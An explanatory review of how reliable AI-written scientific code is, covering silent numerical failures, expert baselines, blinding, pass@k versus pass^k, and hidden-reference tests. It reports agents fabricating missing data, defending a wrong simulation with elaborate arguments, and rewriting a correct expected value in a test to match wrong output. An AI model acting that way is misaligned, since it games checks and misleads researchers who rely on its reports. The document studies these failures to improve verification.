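# How reliable is scientific code written by AI? Blinded tasks, expert baselines and their limits

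## Scientific code, silent errors and the three uses of an expert baseline

Scientific code is software that researchers write to get research results. Hasselbring, Katz and van Nieuwpoort (2026), in *Technology Research Software*, list its usual jobs as collecting, processing, analysing and visualising data, modelling and simulating complex phenomena, and controlling and monitoring experiments. An earlier classification, *Toward Research Software Categories* (2024), puts these jobs in separate categories. A simulation takes equations, such as those for the flow of heat through a metal part, and computes an approximate solution on a grid. Data analysis uses existing measurements to estimate something, such as the effect of a drug. Instrument software turns the raw signals of a detector or telescope into usable numbers and sometimes steers the instrument. In all of these, the output is often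 the only figure anyone has for the quantity. A researcher who computes a stress or a reaction rate for the first time has no other value to check it against, so an error is harder to notice than a wrong seat in a travel booking.

Large language models, which learn from large amounts of text, now write software of this kind. In the simplest setup, single-pass generation, the model reads a description of the task and returns a program without ever running it. An agent is a language model that can run code and revise its work over many steps. It works inside a harness, the software that gives the model tools, limits and instructions. The agent typically reads the task and any accompanying files, drafts a program, runs it, reads the error message or the numbers, then edits the program and runs it again. It usually checks its own work before submitting, which researchers call self-verification.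 *Evolving Roles of LLMs in Scientific Innovation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes the most autonomous scientific systems as cycles of planning, acting, observing and refining that run from the choice of a problem to a finished manuscript.

By December 2026 AI systems are good at scientific coding and improving fast, so a failure rate measured in early 2025 is a poor guide to an agent of late 2026. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, tested 15 models on 17 tasks in finite element analysis, a standard method for computing how structures deform and vibrate. The best model got 87.1% of its programs right in a single pass, without running any of them. On tasks built from existing scientific codebases, *ScienceIDE* (2026) reports success rates of 67.1% and 63.1% for two leading agents with an hour per task. Models have also caught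 up with people at planning experiments, at least within AI research. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, found that the best model needed less than half the computing time of the best human attempts to reach the same score, and that this advantage had doubled about every three months since December 2025. Whole research projects remain much harder. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, had nine frontier agents write 135 follow-up papers on open problems, and none of the papers met all the conditions that scientists had set.

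### Silent failure

When a program crashes, it prints an error message. An agent reads the message and fixes the error, usually within a few rounds. *Can LLMs Solve Science or Just Write Code?* (2026) reports that, in tests of quantum solvers written by models, most of the gain from repeated revision came in the first five rounds.

A silent failure is a wrong result delivered without a crash, warning or other visible sign of error. Nearly every numerical result is off by a little, so a result counts as wrong only if it differs from the reference answer by more than the tolerance. Silent failures can have ordinary numerical causes, such as a time step too long for the equation.

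Some silent errors are crude. *PRBench* (2026), a test in which agents reproduce physics papers, describes an electrodynamics task where the agent's scripts ran without an error but produced no output. Agents typically accept such output as valid, and in the worst cases they make up the missing data. A person who glanced at the empty file would probably catch the error. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) describes a worse case, in which an agent left a term out of an equation because the paper it worked from had left it out. The code was valid and the implementation plausible. Automated checks alone missed the omission, and finding it took a hostile human review and a lot of testing.

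*False Summit and Silent Drift* (2026) uses the term "false summit" for a simulation that appears correct to a user who doesn't know enough to see the error. This is a problem because AI tools appeal most to people working outside their own specialty. Better models may not make such errors easier to notice. Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science*, a roadmap from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, that the fluency of recent models makes unsupported output harder to detect.

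A crash happens at a known place and takes minutes to deal with. After a silent failure, the wrong number enters the next calculation, then a figure, then perhaps a publication or a design, and whoever finally runs into a contradiction has to search every step behind it. Silent failures also make the correct results harder to trust. If one result in ten is silently wrong and nothing marks which one, a careful user has to check all ten, which takes up much of the time the agent saved. The agent cannot help much either, because no error message prompts it to revise the code.

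Silent failures also make up a larger share of failures as models improve, even though the total number of failures can fall. In the quantum solver tests, the weaker models failed mainly by writing code that did not run or by misusing software libraries. *Can LLMs Solve Science or Just Write Code?* concludes that, with more capable models, the main difficulty shifts from writing code that runs to writing code that is scientifically correct.

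### Capability and reliability

Capability is whether a system can ever get a given task right, while reliability is whether a user can depend on the particular result in front of them. A single success rate doesn't separate the two. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that the same average success rate can describe an agent that always fails on the same known tasks and one that fails at random. Users of the first agent can learn which tasks to avoid.

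Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct, so pass@1 is the success rate of a single attempt. Pass^k is the probability that all k attempts are correct. In a worked example from Hamdi and colleagues, an agent tries a task five times and succeeds three times, so pass@1 is 60%. The estimate of pass@3 is 100%, because only two attempts failed and any three must include a success. The estimate of pass^3 is 10%, because only one of the ten ways to pick three attempts out of five consists entirely of successes.

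This gap also appears in real agents, though it is smaller. In one of the harnesses that Hamdi and colleagues tried, Claude Opus 5 reached 96.5% on pass@3 and 77.1% on pass^3. The higher figure is useful only to someone who can tell which of the three programs is correct. Pass@3 does not measure that ability, which is often missing in scientific work.

A researcher who reruns an agent and gets the same number learns that the agent is consistent, but the number may still be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues score the consistency of outcomes on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate on that task. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, while one that always fails scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds.

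Definitions of reliability vary. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) limits it to steady performance over time and across repetitions, and treats robustness, meaning success when conditions change, as a separate property. Rabanser and colleagues include both in reliability, along with predictability (whether the agent's stated confidence matches its actual success) and safety (a limit on how much harm a failure does). Predictability is arguably the most valuable for scientific code, because an agent that reliably flagged its own doubtful results would make silent failures visible, even if it made just as many mistakes. Across 15 models and two general benchmarks, Rabanser and colleagues found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

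### Verification and validation

A program can also produce a wrong result by correctly solving the wrong equations. Engineers have long distinguished this from a programming error. *Verification, Validation, and Predictive Capability in Computational Engineering and Physics* (Oberkampf, Trucano and Hirsch, 2003) sets out the standard definitions. Verification determines whether a program faithfully represents its developer's description of the model and solves that model accurately. Validation determines how well the model represents the real world for its intended use. In the earlier example of heat in a metal part, an engineer might verify the program by running it on a simple shape with a known exact solution. To validate the model, the engineer would compare its predictions with readings from temperature sensors on a real part.

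The missing term described above shows why the difference matters. The error was in the source paper, and the agent's code matched the paper, so comparing the two would not have revealed it. Finding it took people who could reason beyond what the paper said.

Oberkampf and colleagues warn that "verification" and "validation" mean different things in different technical communities, and that the confusion will last. The warning also applies to AI agents, whose "self-verification" can mean anything from comparing a result with an exact solution to glancing at whether the output is positive. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues use the words in roughly the engineering sense, and they regard validation as harder in the physical sciences because it requires measurement. A test that compares an agent's number with one computed by an expert is therefore, at best, a test of verification. If both calculations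 rest on the same mistaken equation, the numbers will agree.

### Three uses of an expert baseline

Scientific code has to be checked against some standard, and an AI agent's own tests are a weak one. Hamdi and colleagues examined 249 failed agent runs and found that in 28.5% of them the agent's tests shared an error with the code being tested. Evaluators therefore turn to experts in the field. An expert baseline is an expert's answer, performance or judgement used as the standard for an AI system. Papers tend to use the term for all three, although each supports different conclusions.

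**The expert's answer can serve as the reference.** An expert solves the problem, and the evaluator compares the agent's output with that solution. In the finite element tests, for instance, the agent's program and a reference program run on the same inputs, and their outputs must agree for every input. This comparison is easy to repeat and requires little subjective judgment. But if the reference answer is wrong, the test rejects correct code and accepts code with the same mistake.

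**An expert's performance can serve as the level to match.** People attempt the same tasks as the machine, and the evaluator compares the scores. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 researchers for their AI research tasks, had at least two of them attempt each task with the same computing and time budgets as the models, and took the best attempt as the baseline. Such choices heavily affect what it means to beat "humans". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) also proposes giving people and machines the same instructions and tools, but it would test a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, whose results would be far easier to match than the best attempt by a specialist. A system that matches experts can still be wrong quite often. If specialists get a difficult simulation right two times in three, an agent at their level gets it wrong one time in three.

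**The expert's judgement as the grade.** An open problem has no known answer to compare with, so experts read the work and judge its quality. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a six-day study in which an agent wrote two papers on open research problems; experts rejected both. Experts can assess things that no numerical test covers, such as whether the work makes real progress. But an expert who reads a polished paper and never runs the code would struggle to catch a silent failure.

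Some designs mix these uses. Lee and colleagues asked scientists what a successful follow-up paper would have to establish, and turned the replies into a rubric, a list of conditions that a submission must meet. An AI system then judged each condition separately.

### Independence and blinding

An expert's judgment is less credible if the expert gains from a good result. An independent expert has no stake in the system under test and took no part in building it. Independence is different from blinding, which withholds information, and a study can have either without the other.

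Task blinding means that a system's developers do not see the tasks until the system and the success criteria are fixed. Without it, they can tune the system to the test, perhaps unintentionally, or choose a definition of success after seeing which one suits them. Grader blinding means that graders do not know whether an AI or a human produced an output, which guards against bias for or against machines. Hidden tests are test cases and reference answers that the agent cannot see while it works, so it cannot fit its code to them. Hidden tests do not guarantee task blinding, since the system's developers may have written them. They are also not always desirable. Lee and colleagues deliberately showed the agents every condition in advance, so that the difficulty lay in doing the research rather than in guessing what the scientists wanted.

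The word "blinded" alone doesn't specify which of these a study had. Medicine has had the same problem for decades. Lang and Stroup (2020), in *Who knew?*, observe that "double-blind" has no standard definition, and that many readers wrongly assume they know whom it covers. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* lists up to 11 groups of people whose blinding should be considered separately, and cites a survey in which trial investigators gave 15 different working definitions of the term, and most believed theirs was the common one. Since 2010, the main reporting guidelines for trials have told researchers to drop the label and state who did not know what.

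Studies of AI in science have the same problem. In the evaluation that *Towards a Medical AI Scientist* (2026) calls double-blind, ten independent experts rated five AI-written papers and 15 human ones with the source concealed. This was grader blinding without task blinding, because the developers themselves had chosen the single task on which the AI wrote its papers. Yang (2026), in *A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation*, did nearly the reverse. An outside coordinator held the 72 "blinded" tasks before any run, but the scientists who had set them judged the results against their own baselines. Yang also founded the company that develops the system. Jaffe and Sherburn instead blinded the separate coding agent that carried out the experiments, which was not told whether the researcher instructing it was a person or a model.

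## Why code that runs can still compute the wrong thing

Good numerical methods keep small errors from growing, so a simulation's output tends to be smooth even if the program solves the wrong equation. A smooth, plausible result is therefore weak evidence that the program is correct. The heat equation, one of the simplest in physics, illustrates this.

### A lost factor of two

The heat equation, u_t = a·u_xx, describes how temperature evens out along a thin rod. Here u is the temperature, u_t is its rate of change in time, u_xx is its curvature along the rod, and a is the diffusivity, which sets how fast heat spreads. If a rod of length 1 has its ends held at zero and starts with temperature sin(πx), which peaks at 1 in the middle, the exact solution is u = exp(−aπ²t)·sin(πx). With a = 1, the peak at t = 0.1 is exp(−0.987) ≈ 0.373.

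Suppose the program uses half the correct value of the diffusivity a. This is an easy mistake to make. The popular Crank–Nicolson scheme averages the curvature at the old and new time steps, so it puts ½ in front of each. A programmer who simplifies the scheme to use only the old time step, but forgets to remove the ½, halves the diffusivity. The program then gives a peak of exp(−0.493) ≈ 0.610, which is 64% too high.

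The output looks correct. The temperature profile is smooth and symmetric, stays between 0 and 1, and decays over time. A heat balance check also passes if the program uses the same faulty value of *a* to compute the heat leaving through the ends.

Numerical analysts have stricter criteria, and the faulty program meets those too. A problem is well-posed if it has exactly one solution and small changes in the data cause only small changes in that solution. The heat equation is well-posed forward in time for any positive a. (Backward in time it is not: a small ripple of the form sin(10πx) would grow more than 10^42 times over the same interval.)

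A method is stable if it does not amplify small errors from one time step to the next. The simplest scheme for the heat equation is stable only if a·Δt/h² ≤ ½, where a is the diffusivity, Δt the time step and h the grid spacing. A bug that halves a makes this condition easier to meet, so the program is less likely to become unstable.

A method converges if its result approaches the exact solution as the grid spacing and time step shrink. For linear, well-posed problems, the Lax equivalence theorem guarantees convergence for any stable scheme whose formulas approach the equation in that limit. But the theorem concerns whichever equation the formulas approach, and here that is the heat equation with a = ½. With time steps short enough that only the grid matters, the faulty program gives these peaks:

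| Grid intervals | Peak at t = 0.1 | Change from the coarser grid | Error against the exact solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6130 | | 0.2403 |
| 20 | 0.6111 | 0.0019 | 0.2384 |
| 40 | 0.6107 | 0.0005 | 0.2379 |

Each time the grid spacing halves, the change in the peak shrinks by a factor of about four, which is the expected rate for this scheme. To a user without the exact solution, the convergence would look normal. But the error in the last column barely changes, because the program is converging to the wrong function. Of these checks, only the comparison with the exact solution fails, because it is the only one that uses the correct *a* from outside the program.

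### Small residuals

Many solvers also print a residual, the amount by which the computed answer fails to satisfy the equations. For a linear system Ax = b with computed answer x̂, the residual is r = b − Ax̂. Solvers commonly stop once r is small compared with b.

The residual only measures how well the computed solution x̂ fits the matrix A that the program built. If the program lost the factor of two when it built A, the residual can be as small as rounding allows even though the answer is 64% too high.

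Even with the right A, a small residual does not guarantee a small error. The condition number, κ = ‖A‖·‖A⁻¹‖, is the largest factor by which the system can magnify a relative error in b. Since x − x̂ = A⁻¹r, the error is at most ‖A⁻¹‖·‖r‖. And since b = Ax, the size of b is at most ‖A‖·‖x‖. Combining the two gives

relative error ≤ condition number × relative residual.

With a condition number of 100, a relative residual of 10^-10 guarantees about eight correct digits. With a condition number of 10^12, the same residual allows an error 100 times as large as the true solution. For example, the equations x₁ = 1 and 10^-12·x₂ = 0 have the solution (1, 0), but a program that returned (1, 100) would have a relative residual of only 10^-10. Actual errors are often much smaller than this worst case, but the user cannot tell from the residual alone how close the answer is to it.

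### Generated simulations with the wrong physics

Language models do write simulations like this. In *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied input files for MOOSE, an open-source simulation platform. A MOOSE file lists each physical term as a separate named object, so a checker can work out which equation the file encodes and compare it with the one in an expert's reference file. The checker gives a score between 0 and 1, and missing or extra terms affect it more than wrong parameters do.

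Three models from early 2026 wrote simulation files for 220 cases and revised them using error messages. After revision, 74–83% of the files ran, but about half of those had the wrong physics, scoring below the 0.85 cutoff for a faithful simulation. These faulty simulations made up 39–40% of all cases. When the models instead got a list of mismatches in the equations, that share fell to 28–31%.

These figures probably overstate the rate of silent failure. Song and colleagues counted a file as running if the solver started, or if no error appeared within two seconds, so some of these simulations might have failed visibly later. Newer models probably also do better. But repairing a file can itself cause silent failures. If a block of the file refers to an undefined material property, a common repair is to delete the block. When that block contains the time derivative, deleting it removes the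 error message but also turns a simulation of how heat spreads into a calculation of the final steady state. *Automated Code Development for PDE Solvers Using Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar problem with a debugging agent that fixed syntax errors over several rounds and occasionally ended up with a solver for a different equation. One such solver reproduced the spreading of a substance but left out its transport by the flow.

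Song and colleagues also made 30 pairs of simulations, each with a correct version and a deliberately altered one. All of them converged, and running them exposed none of the errors. Their checker can miss wrong coefficients, leaving the score near 1 even when the computed fields are clearly off. About one in eight of the imperfect files that models wrote without feedback had only errors of this kind, and these files scored 0.94 on average. The checker could easily miss the lost factor of two.

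*False Summit and Silent Drift* reports a wrong coefficient in a simulation of graphene growth that a newcomer to the field built with AI agents. One agent set the gas velocity at the inlet to 14.6 metres per second instead of 3.45. The check at that stage covered the shape of the flow but not its magnitude, so the error remained for 13 more prompts. In another run, the simulation converged and conserved mass almost perfectly, but graphene covered the surface about 200 times too fast. When the researcher questioned the result, the agent defended it with increasingly elaborate physical arguments. A single case study cannot show how common such failures are, but this one suggests that asking an agent to confirm its own physics is a poor check.

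### The test-oracle problem

In software testing, a test oracle is whatever supplies the correct answer. The heat equation's exact solution can serve as an oracle, but new science usually has none. O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026) point out in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* that scientists who explore data or simulate systems they cannot observe directly do not know in advance what a correct result should look like.

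One partial substitute is to choose a formula for the temperature, work out by hand which heat source would produce it, add that source to the program and check whether the program reproduces the formula. This technique, the method of manufactured solutions, would catch the lost factor of two. However, it only tests the parts of the code that the chosen case uses, and it can't show that the equation suits the real system. Another substitute is to compare runs. For instance, doubling a must have the same effect as doubling the time. The faulty program passes this test because it halves a in every run.

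A test can also repeat the misreading that caused the bug. Suppose an agent misunderstands how a paper defines *a* and uses *a*/2 in the solver. If it then writes a test based on the exact solution, it will probably use *a*/2 there too. The test then compares 0.610 with 0.610 and passes. More tests based on the same misreading would also pass. The shared errors that Hamdi and colleagues found in failed agent runs are of this kind.

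In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) tested an automatic check that traced every number in a report back to the results file and the log of the run. It caught all 49 reports with an inconsistency, but none of the 25 in which the same wrong result appeared in all three places. An AI auditor from a different company than the model that wrote the work flagged 23 of those 25 and identified the actual fault in 21. Dong constructed these faults for the experiment, and honest mistakes may be harder to spot. Still, the result suggests that a second reader can find errors that consistency checks miss.

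Reading the tests is a weak safeguard, because programmers often fail to notice when a test is wrong. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge assertions that a language model had written for short functions. An assertion is a statement that a correct output is supposed to satisfy. The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases (roughly 4 out of 5). In the most extreme example, 92% recognised the correct assertion and 10% the incorrect one. More experienced programmers did no better. The study had no human-written assertions for comparison, so the difficulty may have little to do with AI. The functions were also far simpler than a physics solver, whose tests may be harder to judge.

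### Explanations and the reader's confidence

AI-written code usually comes with a fluent explanation of what it does. The explanation may help readers find errors, which would partly make up for the lack of a known correct output to check against, or it may only make them more confident, which would make silent failures worse. Most controlled experiments on this question have tested members of the public on exam or trivia questions, so they are only indirect evidence about scientists who check code.

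In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the probability that a model's answer was correct. In one part of the study, they varied the length of the explanation while keeping the answer the same. With GPT-3.5, for example, the long version had a median of 115 words, the short version 34, and a bare statement of the answer and how sure the model was 9. People were more confident after longer explanations but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The probability that they rated a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the bare statements, where 0.5 is guessing.

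In a smaller study, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how a model would answer follow-up questions. The model's explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

The evidence on catching errors is more mixed. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, ran a preregistered experiment in which 308 people answered difficult factual questions with a model's help. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave 125 people hard maths, physics and chemistry problems with the model's answers, half of them wrong. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. The table shows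 how the results changed from no explanation to an explanation:

| Experiment | Type of explanation | Agreement when the AI was right | Errors missed when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Supporting details | 67.2% → 78.2% | 78.2% → 82.8% |
| Palod and colleagues | Argument for the answer | 60.4% → 74.0% | 54.2% → 58.0% |
| Palod and colleagues | The model's full reasoning | 60.4% → 75.0% | 54.2% → 54.0% |
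| Palod and colleagues | Arguments for and against | 60.4% → 67.7% | 54.2% → 46.9% |
| *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* | The model's rationale | 62.5% → 89.2% | 72.5% → 52.5% |

Explanations increased people's agreement with right answers in every case, but their effect on wrong answers ranged from slightly harmful to clearly helpful. Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations raise acceptance whether or not the answer is correct, but in their data, reasoning traces left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged. With 25 people per group, differences of a few points could be due to chance.

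The results are probably mixed because explanations help when readers can check them against something. An LSAT question contains everything needed to test an argument about it. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people accepted 83.3% of wrong answers when the explanation was consistent but 69.7% when it contradicted itself. Links to sources also reduced acceptance when there was no explanation. Silent failures in scientific code often give readers nothing to check against, since the code, the output and the explanation can all be consistent with each other.

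Studies of code are scarcer. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), 34 participants trusted an AI code reviewer more when it explained more, but the design could not show whether they caught more errors. Kaufman and colleagues tested this by adding comments that described the assertions. Even accurate comments did not significantly improve the programmers' judgments. Comments that left out part of what the assertion required raised confidence from 3.99 out of 5 with no comment to 4.25, and led to worse judgments than accurate comments did.

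O'Brien and colleagues analysed 527 accounts from a 2025 survey in which researchers described one task they had used an AI tool for and how they had decided that the output was acceptable. The most common check, reported in 52.8% of the accounts, was to run the code. Only 3% mentioned automated tests and 2% a review by another person, though some respondents may have done more than they wrote down. Researchers' confidence in their evaluation was mostly related to how much they trusted the tool and themselves, and had no reliable link to the checks they reported.

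## Tests against hidden reference answers

An evaluator who has a correct reference answer, hidden from the agent, can detect a silent failure automatically by running the agent's program on fixed inputs and comparing the results with that answer.

### How a hidden test works

*FEM-Bench* (Mohammadzadeh, Shor and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on 33 introductory tasks in structural mechanics. In one of the easiest, the model writes a function that computes a beam's stiffness matrix, a 12 × 12 table of numbers that relates the forces on the beam's ends to how the ends move and rotate. The evaluator runs the function on four beams and compares the results with those from the authors' own program, which they had checked against known solutions.

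FEM-Bench also measures how well models write tests. A model's test succeeds only if it accepts a correct program and rejects deliberately faulty ones. One faulty beam program swaps the beam's resistance to vertical and sideways bending. Its stiffness matrix is still symmetric, and moving the whole beam without bending it still takes no force, so a test that checks only those two properties would accept the program. A test on a beam with a square cross-section would also accept it, because such a beam is equally stiff in both directions. A test can catch the swap by using a beam with different stiffnesses in the two directions and comparing its computed deflection with the textbook formula.

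The evaluator also has to choose a tolerance. *PDEAgent-Bench* (2026), a set of 645 tasks in which models write equation solvers, sets one for each task. Its developers measure the error of an ordinary solver against a more accurate reference solution, then allow the model's program up to ten times that error. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote solvers for the Firedrake software library in a single pass, 40.2% of them ran but exceeded the tolerance. Some of these would have passed under a looser tolerance, so any measured rate of silent failure depends partly on the evaluator's choice.

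### Single-pass results on harder tasks

The original FEM-Bench left the best models little room to improve. Gemini 3 Pro solved 30 of the 33 tasks at least once in five attempts, and 26 every time. Hamdi and colleagues therefore built 17 harder tasks, which cover metals that deform permanently, thin plates that bend, materials that separate along an interface, and structures that vibrate. The prompt specifies the equations, the numerical method and the output format. Some tasks repeat a problem with more or fewer ready-made helper functions, so the 17 tasks represent only 11 different problems.

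Each of the 15 models wrote five programs per task without running any of them. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 came first with 87.1% of its programs correct, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon with 82.4% each. DeepSeek V4 Flash came last with 32.9%. Success rates varied more between tasks than between models. On one mesh-generation task, 14 of the 15 models succeeded in all five attempts. On another task, which required the functions that describe bending inside a triangular plate element, only 4 of 75 attempts succeeded.

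With so few tasks, small differences between models mean little. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, derive the uncertainty of an average score:

variance of the average = (variance between tasks + average variance within a task) / number of tasks

More attempts reduce the variance within a task, which comes from chance in the individual attempts, but they don't reduce the variance between tasks. Applying the same reasoning to the task-by-task results gives the 4.7-point gap between Fable and Astra a standard error of about 6.5 points, so Fable's lead could easily be due to chance. This calculation treats the 17 tasks as a random sample of finite element problems, which they are not. As Milletarì and Kundu note, extra attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

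The models differed much more in writing tests, and their ranking changed. Astra led with 82.6% successful tests, while Fable reached 49.9%. GPT-5.6 Luna came third with 74.3%, although only 54.1% of its programs were correct. When Fable had the helper functions, it wrote a correct plate-bending solver in all five attempts, but none of its tests for that solver succeeded, so a model that is good at writing scientific code is not necessarily good at checking it. The score does not distinguish tests that reject correct code from tests that accept faulty code.

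### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Five attempts per task also allow an estimate of reliability. Suppose a model makes n attempts at a task and c of them succeed. The usual estimates are

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and is zero if b is larger than a. The fraction in the first formula is the share of all groups of k attempts that contain only failures. The second formula gives the share that contain only successes.

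In the earlier example of three successes in five attempts, C(5, 3) = 10, so pass@3 is 1 − 0/10 = 100% and pass^3 is 1/10 = 10%. The other cases work the same way:

| Successes in five attempts | pass@1 | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 20% | 60% | 0% |
| 2 | 40% | 90% | 0% |
| 3 | 60% | 100% | 10% |
| 4 | 80% | 100% | 40% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Hamdi and colleagues averaged these values over the 17 tasks. They also ran six of the models as agents in two harnesses. SimpleAgent, which they built for the study, only lets the model run Python code and submit a program. OpenHands, an existing open-source harness, adds tools for editing files, planning and browsing the web. Each cell below gives pass@3, then pass^3, in percent:

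| Model | Single pass | SimpleAgent | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.6 / 65.9 | 96.5 / 77.1 | 91.2 / 78.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.1 / 52.4 | 85.3 / 64.1 | 88.2 / 72.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 70.6 / 38.8 | 80.6 / 38.2 | 76.5 / 37.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 81.8 / 42.9 | 85.3 / 57.1 | 72.9 / 30.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 71.2 / 42.9 | 78.2 / 41.2 | 71.2 / 42.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.4 / 14.1 | 80.0 / 53.5 | 67.6 / 27.1 |

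Letting models run code usually helped, and it helped the weakest model most. SimpleAgent raised pass@3 for all six models and pass^3 for four, while pass^3 fell slightly for the other two. Most of the gains came on tasks that the model had already solved at least once in a single pass. On some tasks, though, an agent did worse than the same model in a single pass. Kimi K3 solved one task in all five single-pass attempts, then used up its token budget in all five OpenHands runs without submitting anything. GPT-5.6 Luna went from five successes to none on a vibration task, and its failures were harder to notice because it submitted a finished program every time.

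For Claude Opus 5 in SimpleAgent, the whole gap between 96.5% and 77.1% comes from four tasks. It solved the other 13 in all five attempts, but solved these four only once, twice, twice and three times. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) notes that pass^k equals the single-attempt success rate raised to the power k if attempts are independent. Opus 5 succeeded in 85.9% of single attempts, so if every task had been equally hard for it, pass^3 would have been about 63%. The actual figure is higher because the failures cluster on a few tasks. This helps a user who knows which tasks those are, but Hamdi and colleagues could identify them only because they had the reference answers. Five successes are also weak evidence of perfect reliability, since an agent that succeeds 80% of the time will succeed in all five attempts about a third of the time.

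The gap between solving a task at least once and solving it every time widens with more attempts. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 solved 93.9% of business tasks at least once in 20 attempts but only 17.6% all 20 times. *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports that scores on general coding tasks fall by a factor of two to three when a model must succeed in all three attempts (pass^3) rather than at least one of three (pass@3).

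Kim, Wilf and colleagues (2025), in *From Reproduction to Replication*, tested whether a model can identify which of its own attempts is correct. The tasks were machine learning experiments with some of the code removed. GPT-4o succeeded 35.3% of the time with one attempt, and 48.2% of the time when the evaluators used the reference results to pick the best of five. When GPT-4o chose among its attempts itself, its success rate rose by only part of that difference. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may choose better.

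### How agents approve wrong code

SimpleAgent told the models to write tests and accepted a program only after at least one run, with no error in the latest one. Even so, the two harnesses together produced 249 finished submissions that failed the hidden tests. Hamdi and colleagues examined the records of these runs to find out why the agents had accepted their own wrong code. They defined six categories, and one run can belong to several:

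| Category | Share of the 249 runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate coverage | 73.1% | GPT-5.6 Sol tested a 3D vibration solver only on a cube |
| Generic consistency checks | 70.3% | GLM-5.2 took a symmetric matrix as a sign that its solver was correct |
| Non-independent verification | 28.5% | Kimi K3 misread a material parameter in both the program and the test |
| Test accommodation | 12.0% | Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected stress with one that matched its wrong output |
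| Unverified change after testing | 6.0% | GPT-5.6 Luna edited a program that had passed, and the new version gave a negative total for a strain that can only accumulate |
| Ineffective assertions | 4.4% | GPT-5.6 Luna allowed an error larger than the expected movement, so an answer of zero would have passed |

The vibration task shows how the two most common problems arise. A finite element program divides an object into small blocks, maps each block onto a standard cube and corrects for the way the mapping stretches or skews it. If the test object is already a cube aligned with the axes, there is no skew and the stretching is the same everywhere, so a mistake in the correction may have no effect. GPT-5.6 Sol tested only that shape, and its solver passed all of those tests but failed the hidden test on a distorted mesh. GLM-5.2 checked the matrix, the response to rigid motion and the volume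 of a unit cube, and its solver also failed on the distorted mesh. Both agents' tests were too easy to reveal the fault, and more tests on cubes would not have helped.

These percentages cover only runs that ended in wrong code. Agents that submitted correct programs may have relied on equally narrow tests, so the figures don't measure how much weak testing raises the risk of failure.

AI models also assigned the categories, using definitions the authors wrote based on more than 20 failed runs they had read. Three models separately classified all 249 runs. They agreed completely on 104, and a fourth model, GPT-6 Astra, decided the other 145. Agreement beyond chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.55 for ineffective assertions to 0.88 for unverified changes, which are easy to see in a record. For the two most common categories it was 0.61 and 0.67. The authors had also refined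 the definitions until the judges agreed well enough, and the judges could agree on a category and still be wrong. The order of the categories is probably right, at least where the gaps are large, but the exact shares are less certain.

Studies of general software suggest the same. *TDD-Agent* (2026) reports that most of its agent's failed programs had passed the agent's own tests. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026), which covers 240 projects, suggests that this is partly because agents tend to base the expected results on what the program already does. A test written that way can detect later changes to the program but not existing errors.

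### A separate tester

An agent that misreads a task may repeat the misreading in its own tests, but a second agent that starts from the task description might not make the same mistake. Hamdi and colleagues tried this by splitting SimpleAgent into a coder and a tester. The tester can run the compiled program but cannot see the source code or the coder's reasoning. It writes its own tests, reruns them on each new version and sends the coder written feedback and the names of the failed tests. Only the tester can submit the program.

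With GPT-6 Astra as coder and Claude Fable 5.1 as tester, pass@3 was 97.6% and pass^3 was 88.8%, the highest scores in the study. With the roles reversed, they were 91.8% and 84.7%. In one of the reversed runs, Fable's first program for a rubber-like material matched a known solution to within about 10^-11, but Astra tried other loads and meshes and found seven failures. After Fable's first correction, Astra noticed that shifting the whole boundary by the same amount moved an interior point to the wrong place. Fable traced this to a wrong derivative, and its third version passed all 27 of Astra's tests as well as the hidden ones.

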